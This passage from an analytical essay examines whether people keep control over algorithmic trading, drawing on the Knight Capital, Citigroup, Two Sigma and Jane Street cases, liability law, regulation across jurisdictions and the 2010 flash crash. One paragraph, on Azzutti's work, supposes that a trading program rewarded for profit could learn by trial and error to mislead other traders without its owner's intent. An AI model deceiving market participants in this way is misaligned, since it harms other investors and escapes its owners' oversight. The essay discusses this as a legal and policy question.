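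Min and Borch conclude that automated markets are prone to normal accidents and that trading firms should adopt high-reliability habits anyway, because these can stop many failures from growing. But they find that a precaution that protects one firm can make the whole market less stable.

Stop-loss orders are a simple example. Suppose firms A, B and C hold a share that trades at £100 and set their stop-losses at £98, £96.50 and £95. When bad news brings the price down to £98, firm A's program sells, which pushes the price to £96.40. That triggers a sale by firm B's program, which pushes the price to £94.90 and triggers a sale by firm C's. Each firm has sensibly limited its loss, but together they have turned a fall of 2 per cent into one of more than 5 per cent.

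Data checks may have had a similar effect in the 2010 flash crash. The New York Stock Exchange's public data ran more than 20 seconds late for some shares, and many firms' programs detected a mismatch in the data and stopped trading when buyers were scarce. MacKenzie describes this as "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" that may have caused collective turmoil. US regulators thought these withdrawals did not play a dominant part in the crash, but researchers have since challenged that view.

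Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how many or how soon, so neither a single crash nor several years without one tests it well. But the point about precautions holds whether or not Perrow was right about nuclear plants, and it supports the precursor reading even if every firm controls its own algorithm.

No firm can solve this problem alone, since a firm that kept buying through a fall would take losses that its competitors avoided. Min and Borch suggest stronger obligations on market makers to stay in the market when prices are turbulent. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires market makers in derivatives to be present for only half a normal trading day. But a firm sometimes has good reason to leave, as Tyler did when it lost its cables, and Min and Borch accept that any such rule would have to allow for this.

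### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Regulators have described several failures in far more detail than a firm would publish voluntarily, but these cases are a selected sample. Regulators tend to notice failures that lose a lot of money or move a market, and they can punish a firm only if it broke a rule. They have also brought few cases of this kind. The SEC's (2013) case against Knight Capital was the first under its market access rule, and Citigroup's was the first under the Prudential Regulation Authority's algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the London barristers' chambers where the regulator's adviser worked. These cases can't show how often controls succeed. They also bias the evidence towards the tool reading, because regulators couldn't fine anyone for the kind of accident Perrow described, in which every firm had behaved properly.

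Knight was a US broker and market maker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years, though Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router took a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. A function called Power Peg had previously done this job, using a counter to detect when the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would now keep sending child orders after the parent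 was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was starting for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. Over several days a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because no written procedure required a second person to check. On the eighth server, any order for the new program would start Power Peg.

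Staff had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

Knight had received 212 small customer orders before the market opened, and Power Peg now sent orders to the market for them without limit. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

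Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The main monitoring screen did not display limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

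Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others short, without owning them. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the fault. Knight could not recover, and a competitor soon took it over.

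This was mostly a failure of management, since the machine ran the code that Knight had left on it. The SEC found that either a simple double-check or a procedure for reading the e-mails could have prevented the disaster. One of Knight's trading groups already shut down some strategies automatically when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to do it. In October 2011 another part of the firm had mistakenly used test data to make real offers and lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

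There is little sign of a conflict between human principals. Knight's chief executive had signed a defective certificate about the firm's controls, but the SEC found that the defect was an unintentional drafting error. Knight's owners bore most of the loss. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight therefore mostly supports the tool reading, because investigators could trace the fault to particular people's decisions, and the remedies were cheap and ordinary. The best evidence for the precursor reading is that experienced staff watched the positions grow and could not find the cause in time. But they did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Losses averaged $10 million a minute, so managers should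 have set those rules before the market opened.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings

Citigroup's accident began with a trader's mistake on 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain. The trader, at the bank's London business, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. He or she typed 58 million into the order screen's box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for the value of the shares. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the order came to about $444 billion.

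A missing data feed then helped hide the mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price. Without the feed, the system used a price of minus 1, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting to see 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

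At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some concerned hard blocks, which traders could not override, but most concerned soft blocks, which they could dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. One of them should have shown the total value of the order, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the figure. A final box showed the value of the remaining part of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

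The order then went to a VWAP execution program, which was to trade it over the rest of the day. Automatic controls continued to remove parts of the order while the program ran.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the order | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Execution system rejects some orders on arrival | $7 billion | $189 billion |
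| Execution system suspends orders during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

Two teams should have caught the error as it happened. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling, and did not at first suspect one of Citigroup's own orders. The second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The trader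 discovered the mistake by noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen.

The machines had one real fault, the false price of minus 1. Otherwise the execution program worked as Citigroup intended, and its gradual selling limited the damage. Automatic controls stopped about 94 per cent of the mistaken order.

Management's failures were more serious. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, and the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5 per cent. Staff raised that threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident.

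Citigroup's managers had received four years of criticism from supervisors and the bank's own auditors, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In August 2020 the auditors pointed out that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. Three months later, after a smaller incident on the same desk, a trader explained that the warning box appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. People who see many false alarms learn to click past them, so the 711 warnings probably offered much less protection than one would expect from their number.

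In May 2021 another Citigroup system produced more than a million unwanted orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. Staff had earlier switched off a duplicate check, and a software bug had disabled the control that would have stopped the orders. That control would also have alerted Citigroup's monitoring teams, who didn't notice the problem until the exchange did. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that by the end of May 2022 Citigroup had corrected a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff identified.

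Nobody appears to have gained from the May 2022 mistake at someone else's expense, but Citigroup had given traders considerable power over the limits meant to restrain them. A trader wants to get orders done, while the bank also wants to catch the rare disastrous one, and a soft block lets the trader decide whether the order goes through. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

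This case strongly supports the tool reading. People made the error and ended it, and managers added the missing block within eleven days. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. But the case is evidence against the idea that firms keep control mainly by having people watch machines, because the staff monitoring in real time stopped none of the sales. Limits that managers had set in advance stopped hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

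### Two Sigma: an employee and the firm's models

Knight and Citigroup made mistakes that almost nobody wanted. A firm can also lose control because the people inside it want different things. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It arises when an agent can benefit from acting against the principal's interests and the principal can't easily check what the agent is doing. In an investment firm, clients are principals who rely on managers, and managers are principals who rely on the researchers who build the models.

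Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund firm that uses computer models to choose investments, settled with the SEC in January 2025 over weak control of those models. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the models. Parameters are numbers that determine how a model behaves, such as how much weight it gives to recent prices, so changing one can alter what a fund buys. The SEC said Two Sigma took four years to deal with the weakness. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

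In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud and money laundering, and the SEC sued him. The SEC alleges that Wu claimed his models produced original forecasts when he had secretly changed them so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The allegations had not been proven when the cases were filed. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described Wu as a fugitive in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*.

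A fund can invest too much if it doesn't know that one of its forecasting models is copying another. For example, a fund might invest £1 million in a share for each independent model that predicts a rise. If two models agree, it invests £2 million because it has more evidence. If the second model is secretly copying the first, the fund still invests £2 million but has only one piece of evidence. When the forecast is wrong, the fund loses twice as much as it would have if it had known about the copying. A researcher whose pay depends on the second model's forecasts is also rewarded for somebody else's work.

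The SEC says that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended, costing certain clients at least $165 million. Stempel reported for Reuters that Wu allegedly obtained a $23.5 million payday. Wu says Two Sigma paid him $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, according to ThinkAdvisor. If the allegations are true, Wu gained, and the firm bore the cost of repaying the clients and of the penalties.

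The models traded on the parameters that people had given them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they malfunctioned. Management failed by leaving access open after staff had raised the problem. The conflict between human principals and their agent is central to this case, unlike those of Knight and Citigroup.

The Two Sigma case gives little support to the precursor reading. The managers and clients lost some of their influence over the investments, but they allegedly lost it to an employee. Such frauds are also older than algorithmic trading. Nick Leeson, who did much of his trading on an exchange floor in Singapore, hid his losses from Barings, a London bank, until they destroyed it in 1995. Models may make such conduct harder to detect, because a changed parameter can show up only as slightly different trades across many accounts. But Two Sigma's own staff had spotted the open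 database years earlier, and managers did not need to understand the forecasts to restrict who could change them.

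## Can the law hold people responsible and change how machines trade?

Nobody can fine a program or send it to prison, so lawmakers hold a firm and, increasingly, named people inside it responsible for each algorithm. The penalties against Knight and Citigroup were based on such rules. The tool reading depends on those rules working and on governments being able to change them when they don't.

### Who answers for an algorithm?

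The main US rule for shares is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them first, because checks take time. Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of US share trading in 2009.

The rule ended the practice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that seem to duplicate earlier ones. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

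These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a fast client cannot set its own financial limits. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule doesn't mention algorithms and applies equally to orders typed by a person, so it doesn't specify how to test a program. In 2017 FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, partly filled this gap by requiring people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as securities traders.

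European law regulates the trading program itself more directly. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment firms and trading venues, firms that trade with algorithms must have effective controls, test and monitor their systems, and tell their regulator what they are doing. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the detailed requirements.

Suppose a firm in Amsterdam writes a new market-making program. Staff must test it away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its launch. At first the program may trade only within preset limits, such as caps on the number of shares and the value of its orders. While it runs, the trader in charge and separate risk-control staff must both watch it, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch the program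 off until a staff member switches it back on. This cutoff would probably have stopped Knight's faulty router within seconds.

The firm also needs a kill switch, and its compliance staff must always be able to contact someone who can use it. Once a year, risk staff write a report on all the firm's algorithms and controls, and senior management must approve the report.

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU and combines it with personal liability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The firm must also certify each year that the staff who approve or oversee its algorithms are fit to do so.

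| Task | US Market Access Rule | EU: MiFID II and RTS 6 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Broker reviews its controls yearly; no set tests for programs | Firm tests each program before launch and after major changes | As in the EU |
| Monitor | Surveillance staff, using immediate trade reports | Trader in charge and separate risk staff, in real time | As in the EU, by staff the firm certifies yearly |
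| Stop | Automatic controls reject orders | Automatic limits and a kill switch | As in the EU |
| Sign | Chief executive, yearly | Designated person at launch; senior management, yearly | As in the EU, with a senior manager who is personally liable |

British regulators have rarely held individuals liable in cases about computers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system, but that case didn't involve trading. In 2024 regulators penalised only the firm in the Citigroup case, although their notices described years of unheeded warnings to its managers.

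### Does liability fit automated trading?

Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that the usual legal standards of fault all work badly for automated trading. In her account, programmers must write a fast program before the trading day begins, so they have to guess how the market will behave and will make some errors however careful they are. Other programs then react to the errors and spread them to other exchanges, sometimes causing far more harm than the firm that made the error could pay for.

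In US cases of fraud and manipulation, the authorities generally have to show intent to deceive or, possibly, extreme recklessness. Yadav accepts that automation makes some of these cases easier, because code and order records are better evidence than the "nudges and winks" of human traders. But a program with a legitimate aim may disrupt the market and make it harder for others to trade, for example by sending and canceling huge numbers of orders because this is the cheapest way to find a good price. If nobody wrote the program to deceive and many competitors do the same, intent is hard to establish. She therefore thinks the law catches familiar tricks and gives dishonest firms a reason to use newer ones.

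Negligence depends on whether a firm took reasonable care. Firms have little reason to prevent errors if regulators tolerate many of them. But if regulators tolerate few, Yadav argues, some firms will take bigger risks to recover the cost of their precautions, and regulators will have too many offenders to pursue. Even a small error by a careful firm can spread.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Yadav gives the example of a toy manufacturer that expects 5 per cent of its toys to be defective and can set money aside for claims. A trading firm can't estimate its liability in this way, and the harm may exceed everything the firm owns.

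A made-up example shows how limited assets can lead a firm to choose a riskier program. The firm owns £100 million and can choose between two programs. The simple one earns £4 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £1 billion of harm. The complex one earns £6 million and has a 1 in 200 chance of causing the same harm. If the firm could pay for all the harm, its expected liability would be £1 million with the simple program and £5 million with the complex one. It would choose the simple program, because its expected profit would be £3 million instead of £1 million. But the firm can pay at most £100 million, so its expected liability is only £100,000 with the simple program and £500,000 with the complex one. Its expected profit is therefore £3.9 million with the simple program and £5.5 million with the complex one, so it chooses the complex one.

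Dividing blame among firms is also hard. Yadav describes how Goldman Sachs mistakenly bought around 800,000 option contracts in seventeen minutes while other firms kept trading with it at a profit. If the law held those firms responsible for continuing to trade, they would have a reason to leave the market whenever something looked odd, which can cause a crash. In this case the exchanges unwound the trades, and the SEC later fined Goldman $7 million under the Market Access Rule.

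Yadav's argument about firms that cannot pay is convincing, but it is also a good reason to make brokers enforce limits before harm occurs, as the Market Access Rule does. Her argument about negligence is weaker. To penalise Knight and Citigroup, regulators only had to show that ordinary controls were missing or didn't work, without deciding whether a program had made a reasonable forecast. Some error may be inevitable, but Knight's didn't have to last 45 minutes.

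Fines are only part of what deters firms, because accidents also lose them money. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, much less than the firm lost in its accident. Citigroup's fines, by contrast, exceeded its trading loss. Neither fines nor losses help much with the cascade of stop-loss orders that Min and Borch describe, and in that case Yadav is right that the law has nobody to blame.

*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) extends the problem to programs that learn. It describes four scenarios with different degrees of human involvement. A program can be manipulated, cause unintended harm, be misused by a person, or manipulate the market on its own.

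In Norway, two day traders worked out how a market maker's program changed its prices after small trades, and they made money from its predictable responses. A lower court convicted them of manipulation, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

Manipulation is hardest for the law to address when no human is the manipulator. A program rewarded for profit might learn by trial and error to mislead other traders. Its owner may not have intended or foreseen this, and may be unable to explain it afterwards. Azzutti therefore recommends a definition of manipulation centred on harm, along with stronger liability and supervision.

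The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already defines much market manipulation by its effects, such as giving misleading signals about price. Regulators can therefore impose administrative penalties without proving intent, though criminal penalties generally require it. This shows that lawmakers can hold a firm responsible for what its trading program does even if nobody intended it, provided that supervisors can detect the conduct.

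### What have regulators managed to prove?

Courts have had little trouble holding people responsible for what their algorithms do when their instructions showed what they wanted. Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, had a programmer write software for spoofing, which meant placing large orders and quickly cancelling them to move prices towards his smaller, genuine orders. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

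The SEC brought its first manipulation case against a high-frequency firm, Athena Capital Research, in 2014. Athena had used an algorithm called Gravy to push the closing prices of thousands of stocks in its favour, and paid $1 million to settle. Both cases fit Yadav's prediction that the law would catch familiar tricks, since traders manipulated closing prices long before they had algorithms.

India's case against Jane Street is bigger and much less settled. Jane Street is a New York firm that trades with its own money and relies heavily on algorithms. On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from the country's markets. It also ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains, about $570 million according to Fortune (2025).

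The case concerns options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The options pay out according to the level of the index when they expire. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) gives figures for 17 January 2024, when some of the options were due to expire. Turnover in the options, which SEBI converted into the equivalent exposure to shares, was 353 times turnover in the shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while only 4,675 traded all three of the biggest shares in the index. Anyone who could move the share prices could therefore make money in the much larger options market.

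SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this by buying bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed up the index. At the same time, it built a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell, and it later sold the shares and futures. SEBI calculated that the group lost about 0.6 billion rupees on shares and futures that day and made about 7.3 billion on options. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that SEBI found distorting trades on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI stressed that large profits don't prove illegality.

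Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, profiting from a gap between the price of an index and the prices of its parts. This involves trading both, so the same purchases can look lawful or manipulative depending on their purpose. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm's lawyers argued that some of the bank shares had moved in the opposite direction to its trades.

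Two earlier reviews may help Jane Street's case. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October* reports that the exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department both examined the trading in late 2024, found no proof of manipulation, and recommended against further action. If so, officials with access to the trading records disagreed about how to interpret them, which is the difficulty with intent that Yadav describes.

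SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024, after reading press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. A regulator should not depend on newspapers to find what it later called by far the largest risks in the market. In February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned the Jane Street group to avoid certain trading patterns and very large positions, but SEBI says the group was still running very large positions in May. SEBI imposed the ban about fifteen months after the first press reports.

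SEBI lifted the ban later in July 2025, once Jane Street had placed the disputed money in escrow. The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to order SEBI to release more documents, including records of the orders and the identities of the counterparties. SEBI replied that those identities were irrelevant. The tribunal heard the arguments in October 2026 and reserved its order, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. That order will concern access to documents, so there is still no final decision on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

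SEBI changed the market's rules much faster than it could establish anyone's guilt. In October 2024, nine months before the ban, it announced limits on expiry-day trading, including a rule that each exchange could offer weekly options on only one index. That rule ended the weekly Bank Nifty contract, and SEBI could impose it without proving that anyone had intended to deceive.

Concern about small investors was one reason for the change. A SEBI study published in September 2024 found that more than nine in ten individual traders in share futures and options lost money over three years. Algorithms accounted for 97 per cent of foreign funds' profits in those markets and 96 per cent of the profits of firms trading their own money. This supports the precursor reading's prediction that gains go to those with faster machines, although individuals chose to place these bets and the winning firms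 had human owners. In September 2026 SEBI also acted against two related Indian entities over what The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes as a similar pattern in smaller shares.

### Do firms follow the rules on controls?

Inspections give a less selective picture than enforcement cases because supervisors also visit firms that haven't had a public accident. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined how ten firms that trade their own money were complying with RTS 6. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most understood their obligations well but varied significantly in how far they met them. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) notes that firms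 had improved their self-assessments.

Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists mostly mundane weaknesses, including incomplete documents, inconsistent test records and too few resources for spotting market abuse. Compliance staff varied in their technical knowledge, and some firms had not made clear who was in charge of which trading controls. That last weakness matters most for personal liability, because a regulator can't easily hold a manager responsible for a control that the firm never assigned to anyone.

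Some of these problems have lasted for years. Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that the FCA asked for better documentation after a similar review in 2018 and warned chief executives about algorithmic controls in 2023. After the 2025 review, the FCA used attestations with two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation is a formal statement, usually signed by a senior person, that the firm has made or will make a particular improvement.

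US inspectors have found a related weakness. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some brokers relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. Some also let a trading venue set their financial limits, even though brokers are required to have direct and exclusive control over them. In the EU, the markets authority ESMA began looking at firms' pre-trade controls after a mistaken Citigroup order set off the European crash of May 2022. In 2024 it launched a joint review of those controls with national supervisors.

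These findings describe firms that could comply but haven't always made the effort. Ten British firms are too few to represent an industry, and the FCA's published observations don't show how serious each failing was. But poor records and unassigned duties are ordinary management problems, and supervisors can get firms to fix them by asking about them more often and penalising firms that don't improve. The failings are much stronger evidence that supervision is weak than that trading machines can't be supervised.

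### Can governments still redirect the system?

Galaz and Pierre (2017), in *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast*, doubt that ordinary methods of government suit algorithmic markets. They use the term "hyperfunctionality" for fast trading, comparing it to an overactive gland that does its own job so vigorously that it harms the rest of the body. They argue that theories of governance assume either a central authority that can make decisions or parties who can negotiate, and that trading within microseconds leaves no time to do either. Markets also connect many countries and kinds of asset, so a problem can change while officials are still defining it.

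The argument about speed is weaker than it seems, because lawmakers can set limits in advance. A speed limit on a road works even though police officers can't react as fast as a car, and the Market Access Rule works in much the same way. It slowed some orders by forcing them through checks, and it has lasted nearly sixteen years. It is a real but modest example of lawmakers putting safety before speed, since firms kept competing on speed afterwards.

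The ease of moving trading to another country is a more serious obstacle. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and doubled the tax in 1986, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. The government was willing to tax trading but couldn't keep it in Sweden, and it abolished the tax in 1991. This happened before algorithms dominated markets, so the cause was how easily money could move between countries rather than how fast machines could trade.

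China shows how far a determined government can go in controlling how machines trade. Its rules on program trading, in force since October 2024, require investors to report their accounts, funds, strategies and software before they start. Under exchange rules that took effect in July 2025, an account counts as high-frequency if it sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The exchanges can charge such accounts higher fees and monitor them more strictly. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese futures exchanges had told brokers to move clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres, which would reduce the fastest traders' advantage.

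Chinese exchanges also intervene in particular cases. In February 2024, after the fund manager Lingjun sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within the first minute of trading, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred its accounts from trading for three days. Such interventions can harm investors. During the crash of 2015, the authorities restricted trading in share-index futures so tightly that almost all of it stopped, including trades that investors used to protect themselves against losses. A state that can stop any trader keeps its own influence over the market, but that does not necessarily give citizens more.

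The United States considered detailed rules for automated trading and then dropped them. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required some firms that traded their own money to register, and it set standards for testing, monitoring and pre-trade limits. Firms would also have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that this put their most valuable secrets at risk, and a 2016 revision made the code harder for officials to obtain.

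The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. Later that year it adopted three broad principles instead, which require exchanges to have rules and controls against disruption and to report serious incidents. The majority reasonably thought detailed rules would soon become outdated, but the principles left more of the design to exchanges, which earn money from fast traders. The narrow vote suggests that the proposal failed for lack of will. China and the EU had already shown, or would soon show, that a government could impose many of the same duties.

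Industry influence, one of the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is one reason why that will may be missing. The US record is mixed. In 2020 the SEC approved a type of order at IEX that protects slower traders from some fast ones. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, sued to overturn the approval and lost in 2022.

The industry had more success against a 2024 SEC rule that would have made many hedge funds and fast trading firms register as securities dealers. Fund associations sued, and that November a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, finding that the SEC lacked the legal authority to make it. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025 under new leadership. Congress could still grant the SEC that authority, so the agency's lack of power may reflect legislators' unwillingness to act.

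These disputes show that firms use their profits to defend favourable rules, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. They don't show that this influence has become irreversible, or that the firms' owners have lost any control over its use. Firms in many industries with large workforces also sue their regulators.

Firms may also have a less visible kind of influence because they know more about their programs than officials do. Yadav warns that the growing complexity of trading worsens this imbalance, even though regulators collect far more data than they used to. In the Jane Street hearings, SEBI's counsel said the regulator had provided more than 10 gigabytes of data, but he still argued that the firm should explain its own trades.

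## Can people follow and explain what happens at machine speed?

Trading records like those SEBI held on Jane Street are only a starting point for understanding a market. People can follow events as they happen, reconstruct them afterwards or predict them, and being good at one doesn't make them good at the others. Seismologists, for example, can reconstruct an earthquake in detail but can't predict when the next one will happen.

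Researchers have studied the flash crash of 6 May 2010 more closely than almost any other half-hour of trading but still disagree about its cause.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and CFTC published their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, almost five months after the crash. On the day of the crash, shares had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and by mid-afternoon the main US indices were down more than 4 per cent.

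At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Selling E-minis protects a fund against a fall in the shares it owns. The official report did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

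The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that it took no account of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had just traded, the program would sell 1,800 in the next minute. If other traders passed those contracts among themselves and trading doubled to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even if no new long-term buyer had arrived. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount using several programs and human traders who paid attention to price.

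High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, accepting the prices other traders were offering. Then, in what the official report calls a "hot potato" effect, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, nearly half the market's total, but added only about 200 to their combined holding. Most of that trading did not move contracts to investors who wanted to keep them.

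Meanwhile, offers to buy E-minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, as buyers withdrew. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME's parent company, told the US Senate that sales of only 1,100 contracts by several traders then pushed the E-mini down 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, the market reopened slightly higher and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

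Many shares kept falling after the futures price had begun to recover. Traders who profit from price gaps had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York. Some firms' programs had stopped automatically, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. With most real offers gone, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", the absurd prices that market makers posted to meet their duty to keep quoting. The consultancy Accenture traded at about $40 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and near $40 again a minute later.

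By 3:00 most prices had recovered. That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, which covered more than 20,000 trades. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. People had overruled only the machines' most extreme prices, using a cut-off they chose after the trades had happened.

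Almost nobody could tell what was causing the Flash Crash while it was happening. *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (Borch, 2016) traces the news coverage minute by minute. At 2:58, CNBC described a sell-off that was feeding on itself. At 3:22, after the worst was over, the Wall Street Journal was still asking on its website whether to blame computerised trading, a technical fault or a typing error.

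### Why did it happen?

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out within two weeks and offered several possible causes. The final report put most weight on the large sale in an already nervous market. Even then, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". He also blamed bad news from Europe and a shortage of buyers.

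CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran, and that more than half of the order traded while prices were rising again. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but its point about the recovery is fair. CME also urged regulators to require brief automatic pauses in the markets that lacked them.

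Its point about volume is weaker, because high-frequency firms were passing contracts to one another, which raised total volume and made the sale look small. According to the official report, in the 13 minutes to the bottom, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000, which left 30,000 for short-term traders to hold. The fund company had sold about 35,000 by then, more than those 30,000. This doesn't prove that the sale caused the crash, because other people might have behaved differently without it, but the sale was much bigger than the 9 per cent figure makes it look.

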